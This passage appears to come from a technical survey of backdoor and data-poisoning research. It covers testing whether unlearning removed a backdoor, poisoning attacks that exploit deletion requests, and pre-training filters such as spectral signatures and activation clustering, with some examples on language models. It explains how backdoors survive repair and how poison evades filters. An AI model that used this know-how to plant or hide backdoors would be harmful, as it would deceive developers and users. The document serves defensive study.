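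An attacker who expects a decoy can prepare for it. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, so that removing ordinary backdoors won't affect it. Huang and colleagues cite work from 2026 on backdoors built to survive repeated fine-tuning, using poisoned examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of clean examples. Neither group tested its method on such backdoors.

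Durability can vary even without such a design. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived a decoy and planted them again, using training examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the decoy erased four of the five.

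## Checking that the poison is gone

Defenders rarely have a clean model to compare with the repaired one, so they have to rely on tests to check whether the repair worked. A model can pass several of the usual tests while a backdoor remains active.

### Testing the known trigger

The obvious test is to add the trigger to new inputs and measure the attack success rate again. Suppose the attack fails on all 1,000 inputs. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when

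*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If an attack fails on all 1,000 inputs tested after unlearning, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at most about 0.3%. For *n* inputs without a success, the limit is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs. A rate of 0.3% means one success in about 330 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try as often as they like.

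Many published tests are much smaller. In the film-review experiment, only 58 test reviews contained the trigger "Disney", so even if the trigger had failed in all 58, its true success rate could still have been about 5%. A clean model's rate may also be above zero, so the defender may have to compare two rates. Telling a rate of 2% from a clean model's 1% takes roughly 2,000 inputs per model.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of those on which the attacker will use the trigger. A defender who tests a trigger on a thousand daytime photographs of stop signs learns little about whether it works at night, and nothing about a second trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) gives an example from retrievers, the programs that pick documents for AI search agents. The researchers planted their own backdoor in a retriever that already had one, then unlearned theirs. On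 512 test examples, their trigger's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's original backdoor survived. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a similar procedure had removed most of the original backdoors from agents, so a defender can't infer one result from the other.

### Comparing clean accuracy with the right baseline

Repairing a model usually changes its clean accuracy, and researchers tend to report the drop from the poisoned model's accuracy as the effect of removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that the drop also depends on how much the repair would damage any model and on how well the poisoned model was trained.

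As a control, Xu and colleagues train a second model in the same way as the poisoned one, but with the poisoned examples replaced by their unmodified originals. They apply the same repair to both models. The control has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is due to the repair method itself. They call this loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a standard test bench for backdoor defences. They put a BadNets patch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran 11 repetitions. The software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so each twin's training data included about ten poisoned images. They used a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for four of the eight repair methods.

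| Repair method | Poisoned model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU, another unlearning method | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Further training hardly lowered the twins' scores, whereas ABL lowered them by 33.2 points. SAU lowered the twins' scores by nearly twice as much as the poisoned models'. The poisoned models had started about two points below their twins and had less to lose, and after SAU they were still 0.76 points behind, so their smaller drop doesn't mean that the poison made the repair less damaging. Xu and colleagues therefore report the tare beside the usual figure and don't claim to have isolated the loss caused by removing the poison.

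The starting point can even make a repair that lowers accuracy appear to raise it. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end, which improves the final accuracy. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, the first reduction in step size is scheduled for the 100th pass through the data, but training stops after 100 passes. These models end up undertrained, so almost any further training improves them. One of the three is WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. Three repair methods raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. Giving the *BadNets* twins the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

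Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on these undertrained models. One had reported that its method improved accuracy by 3.4% on WaNet. In the rerun, the method also raised the accuracy of a twin model with no backdoor by 2.43 points.

A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't retrain the same model without them for comparison. Xu and colleagues suggest instead using a separately trained clean model with the same design and training settings. For methods that give consistent results, this substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average, though most of their evidence comes from small image classifiers. Accuracy on clean data can't show whether the backdoor is gone, because a repair that does nothing leaves that accuracy unchanged.

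### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The simplest version relies on the fact that a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. It classes an example *z* as a member of the training set if

ℓ(θ; *z*) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold. The tester might choose τ so that the test wrongly flags 1% of the examples that were never in the training set. If unlearning has worked, the test should flag about 1% of the forget set too.

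Membership inference, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training set, is a natural test for privacy. But it often fails to recognise examples that are still in the training set, and then passing the test is little evidence that the model has forgotten them. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the eight unlearning methods they tested did well on it, although a more sensitive test showed that none had fully removed the forget set's influence. Stronger versions of membership inference compare the model with hundreds of others, some trained with the example and some without, which takes a lot of computation.

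A low error on the forget set is also hard to interpret. A clean model should disagree with the attacker's label on a mislabelled picture, so successful unlearning should raise the error there. With clean-label poison, a clean model would probably still recognise the altered truck as a truck, so the error would probably stay low. Pawelczyk and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary deletions. A retrained model should fail on the forget set if the set was an entire class, but do about as well as before if it was a random sample.

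The test's main weakness against backdoors is that it checks individual training examples, whereas a backdoor affects new inputs. A mail filter might learn to block the attacker's ten emails because of their wording and still let through any new advertisement that contains "zephyr". The test also misses poison that the defender hasn't found, because that poison isn't in the forget set.

### Planting noise to audit a method

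The more sensitive test uses Pawelczyk and colleagues' harmless poison, the recorded noise in some of the training inputs. For each chosen input *x*, the noise ξ comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation ε in every coordinate, and the model trains on *x* + ξ with the correct label. After unlearning, the tester computes, at the clean input,

*I* = (*g* · ξ) / (ε‖*g*‖), where *g* = ∇ₓ ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*).

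Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, not the parameters. If the model never trained on the noise ξ, then *g* is independent of ξ, and *I* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise has influenced the model, the standard deviation stays at 1 but the mean shifts to a nonzero value μ.

The paper's formulas treat this shift as positive, but its charts show a negative one. A negative shift makes more sense, because training on *x* + ξ lowers the error in the direction of ξ. Only the distance from zero matters for the test, so the figures below leave out the sign.

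Suppose 750 noised inputs have a mean score of 0.3. The standard error of the mean is 1/√750, or about 0.037, so the mean is about eight standard errors from zero. That is overwhelming evidence that the noise still influences the model. But the test can hardly identify any single noised input. To flag only 1% of unrelated noise, the tester must set the threshold at 2.33, and the share of the planted noise that scores above it is

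1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.3) ≈ 2%,

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *t*. Out of 750 inputs, the test would flag about 16, compared with seven or eight by chance. Averaging makes the difference because a shift too small to see in one score becomes clear over hundreds.

In a real case with 750 noised CIFAR-10 images, noisy training on the retain set lowered the mean from 0.346 to 0.234. This removed only about a third of the shift and left the mean more than six standard errors from zero. The detection rate at 1% false positives would fall only from about 2.4% to 1.8%, while complete removal would bring it to 1%. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the eight methods using this detection rate, so small differences in it can be important.

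None of the eight methods matched retraining on ResNet-18, and neither did any of the seven they tested on GPT-2. Some reduced the trace, but which ones depended on the model:

- Further training on the retain set usually failed to remove the noise, although it kept accuracy high.
- Gradient ascent helped on ResNet-18 but brought no similar improvement on GPT-2.
- On the version of GPT-2 that picks a label, EUk and noisy training reduced the trace, and SCRUB did so to some extent.
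- Giving noisy training more steps generally removed more of the noise, but on GPT-2 the method lowered accuracy by about 10%.
- CFk, NegGrad+ and SSD also left a detectable trace.

The results were similar when the noised inputs made up 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% of the training data.

The test needs only one training run, and preparing the noise takes about half a minute for ResNet-18, compared with about a week for the gradient-cancelling attack. The test becomes more sensitive as inputs get larger, since each coordinate carries some of the noise. For text, Pawelczyk and colleagues add the noise to the token embeddings.

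However, the developer must plant the noise before training and keep a record of it. The test can therefore check an unlearning method, but it can't find an attacker's poison, because the developer doesn't know what the attacker altered. A developer could add noise to a few hundred examples in every training run and include them in any later forget set. If their scores stayed away from zero, the unlearning would clearly be incomplete. A score of zero would be less conclusive, because removing random noise may be easier than removing a backdoor. EUk reduced the noise in one version of GPT-2 but left the "Disney" backdoor fully working in another.

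### Teaching the model the attack again

A backdoor can stop working while much of it remains in the parameters. To find out how much, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to restore backdoors in repaired image classifiers (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*). They trained the classifiers for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, so fewer than 50 if the attacker had poisoned 5,000.

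Every ordinary repair method that was tested failed. For two of the best, further training brought the attack success rate back to about 82% and 85% on average, while clean models given the same training stayed at a low rate. The comparison with clean models is essential because enough poison will plant a backdoor in any model, so only unusually fast learning shows that part of the original backdoor remained.

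Models repaired using the real trigger and correct labels also resisted the return of the backdoor after extra training. Min and colleagues think this is because the other repairs leave the parameters too close to those of the backdoored model, so a little training can bring the backdoor back. They designed a method that pushes the parameters further away, and it kept the attack success rate low after the extra training.

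*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in models that answer questions about pictures. Poisoned and clean fine-tuning changed the parameters in nearly the same main directions, except for one that was almost at right angles to anything in the clean model. Removing such directions brought the attack success rate to almost zero. Four existing repair methods kept at least 93% of the change along these directions, by a measure based on squared lengths.

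By the same measure, Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17%. OrthoPurify works by deleting the directions being measured, so the fall in the attack success rate is better evidence for it than this low score.

Relearning matters most when someone else will fine-tune the model on data that an attacker can reach. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) shows that an attacker can also plan for later training, by hiding a backdoor so well that trigger tests find almost nothing. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate reached 94.07% on a ResNet-18 with a *BadNets* trigger, although some fine-tuning methods left other models below 10%. A developer therefore needs to repeat the trigger test whenever the parameters change.

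### Altering the trigger

Most attackers can't retrain a deployed model, but they can change its inputs. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. They used the same change for every picture and limited it to about 13 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

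Zhu and colleagues tested six repair methods against seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. One method, FST, reduced the average attack success rate to 2.40%, but an attacker who could read the model's parameters raised it to 96.49% by altering the triggers. An attacker who could only send inputs and see the scores reached 55.27%. They also compared activity in the neurons most involved in the backdoor, on a scale from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. Many repaired models scored high even though the original trigger hardly worked.

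But small, carefully chosen changes can also fool models that have no backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models, with the attacker reading the parameters in both cases:

| Network and dataset | Clean model | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |

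The 94% success rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because the search did nearly as well on a ResNet-18 that had never had one. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is much stronger evidence. Min and colleagues had the same problem when their first search for input changes that would reactivate a backdoor also found changes that fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for such changes.

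The control matters for newer results too. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the original trigger shifts a model's internal representation of a picture, then searched for other changes to the picture that cause the same shift and produce the attacker's label. Two repair methods had cut the original trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 7% and 21%, but the new triggers worked 63–87% of the time. They often worked even after the researchers had trained the model on the original trigger with correct labels, the repair that had resisted relearning.

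Abad and colleagues argue that matching the internal shift shows that their triggers use the backdoor. However, they allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels and tailored them to each picture, so their search had more freedom than Zhu and colleagues' search. On unrepaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary search with the same limit and no guidance from the shift succeeded at least 93% of the time. They report a success rate close to chance on clean models, but only for the original trigger.

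Repair itself might make a model easier to fool, so comparing a repaired model with a clean one under the same search can't show that a backdoor survived. Running the search on an unpoisoned model that has gone through the same repair would separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues used this kind of control when measuring accuracy.

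## Attacks that exploit the unlearning process

A service that deletes data on request lets users change the model twice, first when they upload examples and again when they withdraw them. An attacker can plan the two changes together and choose when to make the second.

### Poison that a deletion request releases

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack called camouflaged poisoning. The attacker adds two sets of examples to the training data, a poison set and a camouflage set that cancels its effect, so the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the service to delete the camouflage set, and the poison takes effect.

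In the earlier one-parameter model, a poisoned point at 100 moved θ from 0 to 1. If the attacker also adds a point at −100, the two points cancel out and training settles at θ = 0. Deleting the point at −100 then moves θ to 1.

For image classifiers, Di and colleagues built both the poison and the camouflage with the gradient matching from *Witches' Brew*. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a deer as a bird. The poison consists of slightly altered bird pictures, made as in the original attack. The camouflage consists of altered deer pictures whose combined gradient matches that of the target picture with its correct label, "deer". The attacker computes the camouflage on a model that has already been trained on the poison. Every altered picture keeps its correct label, and no pixel changes by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels.

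Di and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a social network's filter to pass an indecent picture of a politician as safe. Ordinary poison would take effect as soon as the network deployed the filter, but camouflage lets the attacker delay the effect until just before an election.

In the basic version, the attacker knows the design of the victim's network and can compute gradients on a trained copy, for example because they have the training data. Di and colleagues report that the attack can also succeed when the victim trains a different network, though they tried only three targets for each pair of networks. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, poison and camouflage each made up 0.6% of the data, or about 300 images each. The full attack succeeds only if the model classifies the target correctly before the deletion and wrongly after it. The table gives the reported percentages as counts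 out of five targets per network.

| Network | Wrong after deletion | Also correct before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The full attack worked 14 times out of 30. Average clean accuracy, both before and after the deletion, never fell half a point or more below that of a model trained without the attacker's changes. In most of the failures, the poison worked but the camouflage did not hide it. Stronger poison is harder to hide. In another test on ResNet-18, 1% camouflage hid 1% poison in four of five cases but 2% poison in only one of five.

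Di and colleagues point out that an attacker can test several versions of an attack on their own copy of the model, then submit one that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one works. But this assumes that the submitted version will also work on the victim's model, which starts from different random parameters.

### Why exact retraining carries out the attack

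In these tests, the victim handled each unlearning request by retraining from scratch on *R*, which here contains the clean data and the poison but not the camouflage. Exact unlearning must produce the resulting model, *A*(*R*), and the attacker has arranged the data so that this model is harmful. A more accurate unlearning method therefore makes the attack more reliable.

Di and colleagues expect the attack to work against any approximate method that provably comes close to retraining. They tested one approximate method without such a proof, the early version of gradient ascent that undoes stored parameter changes, and the full attack worked for two of five targets.

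Other researchers have used camouflage to hide backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares the poisoned and camouflage examples without access to the provider's model, and then needs only the deletion function that every user has. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack called BAMU, in which the attacker withdraws the camouflage through a series of requests, activating the backdoor gradually. A service that looks for a sudden change after a deletion could miss this attack.

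### Making deletions expensive

Certified removal has to retrain from scratch once its possible errors exceed a budget, and Marchant and colleagues designed examples that use up this budget quickly. When the method deletes an example by shifting the parameters by Δ, it adds

γ ‖*X*‖ ‖Δ‖ ‖*X*Δ‖

to its running limit on the error. Here *X* is the table of the remaining examples' features, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the error can change. Doubling Δ quadruples the amount added. The attacker therefore makes small changes to some examples, leaving their labels alone, so that deleting them requires large shifts.

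All the tests used logistic regression. The attacker controlled some user accounts and requested the deletions one at a time. The table shows the average number of quick deletions before the method had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Attacker's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s only | 132 | 8.15 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
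| Smartphone motion sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 |

The attack changed the model's initial accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Marchant and colleagues put retraining at about 1,000 times the computation of a quick deletion. At that ratio, the average deletion on the 3s and 8s would take about 13 times as much computation under attack. The attacker doesn't need the real training data. With similar data from another source, the figure for handwritten digits was 19.0 instead of 18.5.

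A service can make its model less sensitive to single examples by increasing the penalty on large parameters. On the 3s and 8s, a tenfold increase raised the number of quick deletions under attack from 8.15 to 512 but lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%.

Classifiers like naive Bayes are immune to this attack because deleting an example from them takes the same amount of time whichever example it is. Most deep networks don't support certified removal, so for now the attack threatens only services that use other simple models.

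### Requests that name only clean data

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) presents UNCLEAN, an attack whose deletion requests contain only unaltered examples, so a service that inspected the requests would find no altered examples.

Deleting clean data can be enough for an attack to succeed against the vote-counting mail filter. Suppose the attacker's emails give the word "zephyr" ten votes for "legitimate", and other people's emails give it twelve votes for "spam", so the filter blocks advertisements that contain the word. Deleting three of the other people's emails changes the vote to ten to nine for "legitimate", and the attacker's advertisements get through.

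In UNCLEAN, the attacker plants a signal in the training data that is too weak to work as a backdoor, then asks the service to forget the clean originals of the altered examples, which amplifies the signal. The paper reports that the attack works with the main existing unlearning methods and across network designs. Exact retraining might amplify the signal less, because it only leaves the clean examples out, whereas methods based on gradient ascent push the model away from them.

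Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that a real service should delete data only at the request of whoever submitted it, a rule that UNCLEAN breaks. In their own attack, which follows the rule, the attacker uploads trigger pictures and camouflage pictures, all correctly labelled, and later asks for some of the camouflage to be deleted. They report that, with several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the backdoor was less active before the deletion and more active afterwards than those of competing attacks.

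### Withdrawing a backdoor after using it

An attacker can also use a deletion request to hide a past attack. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, built a backdoor that works from the start and stops working when the attacker withdraws a few of the poisoned examples.

The trigger is a faint, smooth pattern that a small network generates for each picture. To design it, the attacker trains a substitute for the victim's model, simulates the deletion, and adjusts the pattern so that it works before the deletion but not after. The attacker then adds the pattern to pictures that already belong to the target class, so all the labels are correct.

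Song and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data (2,500 images in CIFAR-10) and later withdrew some of the poisoned images, 250 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from the ten-class ImageNet subset. They attacked two versions of ResNet-18 that unlearned data with either Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update or UnrollSGD, another approximate method. The table shows results for a trigger designed for the first-order update.

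| Dataset and unlearning method | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first-order | 98.36%, 25.12% | 94.34%, 90.05% |
| CIFAR-10, UnrollSGD | 98.36%, 4.42% | 94.34%, 82.93% |
| ImageNet subset, first-order | 79.33%, 13.70% | 85.92%, 78.25% |
| ImageNet subset, UnrollSGD | 79.33%, 0.00% | 85.92%, 71.67% |

The withdrawal is easier to notice than the fall in attack success suggests. Clean accuracy dropped by 4 to 14 points, and an owner who saw such a drop after deleting 250 pictures would probably investigate.

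The attack also seems to depend on approximate unlearning removing more than was requested. In CIFAR-10, 2,250 poisoned images, or 4.5% of the data, stay in the training set. When Song and colleagues poisoned only 3% from the start, the attack success rate was 89.93%, so exact retraining on the remaining data would probably restore the backdoor. UnrollSGD also reduced the success rate of an existing clean-label backdoor, which was not designed to be withdrawn, from 98.53% to 17.56%. This suggests that the unlearning method itself causes much of the drop.

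Those 2,250 pictures are also evidence. If the service has kept the earlier model, it can still trace the attack using the methods described above. If it has overwritten that model, an investigator who tries the trigger on the current model may find nothing.

### Which services are exposed

These attacks require a service that trains its model on data from strangers and updates the model when they withdraw that data. A photo site that trains a classifier on its users' uploads could meet both conditions. An attacker can open several accounts, upload pictures and then delete them. However, many services may delete only the database record, which leaves the model unchanged.

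The attacker also needs a lot of examples. Poison and camouflage together made up 1.2% of the data in Di and colleagues' main tests, which would be 120,000 pictures on a site with ten million. A fixed number might be enough regardless of dataset size, as it was for backdoors in language models, but Di and colleagues tested only small datasets. The attack is most plausible against a small service or a model that a company fine-tunes on its customers' data.

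A web-scale language model is a much harder target. An attacker can easily plant pages, but would then have to get the developer to remove some of them from a trained model. Retraining the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer is unlikely to do it at a stranger's request. The attacker could instead take the camouflage pages offline and wait for the next model, which requires no deletion request. But the attacker could not choose when that model is trained, and the developer might use an older crawl that still contains the pages. The gradient-matching camouflage has also worked only on images, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly.

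Language models are most vulnerable to these attacks through fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model on customers' conversations and repeats the fine-tuning whenever enough customers withdraw their data, an attacker has much the same access as on the photo site.

### Safeguards on deletion requests

The simplest safeguard is to check that whoever requests deletion submitted the data. This blocks UNCLEAN if the clean originals belong to other people, though an attacker might upload those too. The check does nothing against camouflaged poisoning, in which attackers delete their own examples, and Zhao and colleagues' attack was designed to pass it. A service could also respond to a partial withdrawal by examining the account's remaining data. To evade this, an attacker would have to submit the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts.

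Checking the content of unlearning requests has worked poorly in tests. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack that uses harmless-looking but unusually informative examples. On CIFAR-10, none of the tested detectors that look for poison among training examples found them. Di and colleagues found that the distances of their altered pictures from the class average in the network's internal representation were spread much like those of clean pictures. Marchant and colleagues considered rejecting examples that have a large influence on the model, but some honest examples do too.

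Batching means collecting unlearning requests and carrying them out together, for example once a month. It limits the slow-down attack because the service retrains at most once per batch, however many requests the attacker sends. Against camouflaged poisoning, it only removes the attacker's control over timing. European privacy law limits how long a service can wait, because it requires erasure "without undue delay".

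Testing the model after each deletion would probably expose the revocable backdoor, because clean accuracy falls, but it would be less reliable against camouflaged poisoning. In Di and colleagues' main tests on CIFAR-10, deleting the camouflage changed average clean accuracy by about half a point or less for four of the six networks, but lowered it by 2.9 points for ResNet-50 and 2.2 for MobileNetV2. On two small subsets of ImageNet, where the attacker altered about 13% of the training pictures, accuracy varied by up to seven points. Even a noticeable drop would not reveal the attacker's target, a picture the service has never seen. For backdoors, the service could search again for triggers after every deletion, but such searches can miss faint patterns.

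Keeping the earlier model looks more promising against camouflaged poisoning, because that model still classifies the target correctly. The photo site could run both models on new uploads and send a picture to a human moderator whenever the old model classifies it as unsafe and the new one classifies it as safe. Two separately trained networks classify many pictures differently by chance, so the moderators would get many false alarms. Di and colleagues did not test this comparison or batching.

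The earlier model also still contains what it learned from the deleted data. Marchant and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a model can count as personal data, in which case keeping the earlier model might breach the deletion request. Even if keeping it were lawful, it would have to stay private, because *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that recover what the service deleted by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

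## Filtering data before training

An example that a developer discards before training never has to be unlearned. Before training, however, there are no model errors for the developer to trace, so a filter has to identify poisoned examples from the data alone.

### Removing outliers

Many filters discard examples that look unlike the rest. The idea is that poison resembling clean data can hardly change the model, so effective poison should look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind on classifiers with two classes. Each filter scores every example and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

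| Filter | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far the example is from the average of its class |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | The error on the example of a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | How much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | The distance to the fifth-nearest example |

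None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these five filters, but the designers of those attacks had mostly ignored filtering. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five.

The last three filters are sensitive to a few examples, so an attacker can evade them by placing poisoned points close together. Each point then has near neighbours, and the main directions of the data are more likely to include the group. The model is also more likely to fit a group than a single point, which lowers the error on those points. Grouping does not weaken the attack against two common linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues proved that if some set of poisoned points can produce certain parameters, the same amount of poison at just two locations, one per class, can produce them too. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed.

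The distance and slab filters depend on the class averages, which a small amount of poison barely changes. The attacker can therefore calculate the filters' limits in advance and search within them for the most harmful points, such as the eleven points at 10 in the one-parameter model.

Even with the data filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacker had large advantages in these tests, such as knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were also linear. Nobody read the examples, though a person might have noticed that a poisoned email contained no proper sentences.

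### Spectral signatures

A small trigger changes a picture far less than ordinary pictures of the same class differ from each other, so a filter that compares pixels will probably miss it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead compared a trained network's internal representations of the pictures. A backdoored network's output depends on the trigger, so the trigger should have a large effect on these representations.

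The defender first trains a network on the unfiltered data. For each class, a program then takes these steps:

1. Record the list of numbers *R*(*x*ᵢ) that a late layer of the network produces for each picture *x*ᵢ.
2. Subtract the class average *R̄* from each list.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Give each picture the score τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
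5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures that the defender expects.

Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose a class has 90 clean pictures and 10 poisoned ones, and each representation consists of two numbers. Half of the clean pictures are at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), while the poisoned ones are all at (5, 0). The average is (0.5, 0). The variance is 2.25 along the first axis and 0.9 along the second, so *v* points along the first. Clean pictures score 0.25 and poisoned ones 20.25. Discarding 15 pictures removes all 10 poisoned pictures and five clean ones.

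If the poisoned pictures were at (3, 0), the variance along the first axis would be only 0.81, so *v* would point along the second axis. Clean pictures would then score 1 and poisoned ones 0, and the program would discard 15 clean pictures and none of the poisoned ones.

Rare poison has to stand out more to be found this way. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

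where the two μs are the groups' average representations, σ² limits each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the share of poison in the class. For a class with 10% poison, the averages must be about 8σ apart. At 0.00016%, the share of poison in the 250-document study's largest model, they would have to be about 1,900σ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

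In the main tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures. Filtering left at most 57 of the 250 and at most seven of the 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's, even when 57 poisoned pictures remained.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the program discards the same number of pictures from every class. With ten classes and an expected 500 poisoned pictures, it discards 750 from each class, or 7,500 in total. Even if these include all 500 poisoned pictures, its precision is only 6.7%. This may partly explain why spectral signatures had such low precision in the Δ-Influence comparison.

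The method fails when the network represents poisoned and clean pictures in much the same way. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on sets of 800 pictures from the target class, 100 of which were poisoned. The method flagged 135 pictures in each set, but in most cases none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

### Activation clustering

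Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the untrusted data. Their method relies on the network using different features to arrive at the same label. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of the sign itself, but it classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker.

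For each class, a program records the activity of the last hidden layer, reduces it to a few dimensions and divides the pictures into two clusters. In the tests, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. But the program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

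- Train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If the model assigns most of the "speed-limit signs" to the class "stop sign", they are probably poisoned.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas poison usually forms a small cluster.
- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Scores above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggest poison.

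The first test requires another training run, but it also reveals the true class of the poisoned pictures. A person can check the result by looking at a mosaic of the suspect cluster. In one case, a cluster labelled as speed-limit signs consisted of stop signs with a yellow note stuck on them.

Clean-label poison would pass a check for wrong labels because its labels are correct. Subtle triggers can also defeat clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering doesn't separate poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 pictures well when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues had removed most poison of this kind with spectral signatures, so whether filtering works seems to depend on details of the attack and the network.

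Both methods require a complete training run before filtering starts. This is practical for a small image classifier or for fine-tuning, but it would roughly double the compute needed to pretrain a large language model.

### Filters for text

Developers of language models already filter web text, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. They apply simple rules first, such as limits on document length and repetition, and then trained classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a similar sequence to remove documents about biological weapons from pretraining data. A word list clears about 92% of the documents as safe to keep, and only the rest go to a classifier fine-tuned on 198,184 documents to recognise the topic, which keeps the computation manageable. A defender against poisoning can't copy this directly, because poisoned documents may be about any topic.

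A perplexity filter discards text that a language model predicts poorly. It would probably catch the poison in the 250-document study, because that poison contained hundreds of random tokens. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes another attack whose poison was not designed to look natural, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

Fluent poisoned text easily passes perplexity filters. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so a perplexity filter would discard clean answers first. Similarly, in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than discarding examples at random.

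Filters that examine meaning have also performed poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on poison made up of sensible questions and answers. Most configurations found no poison, and even the best missed more than half.

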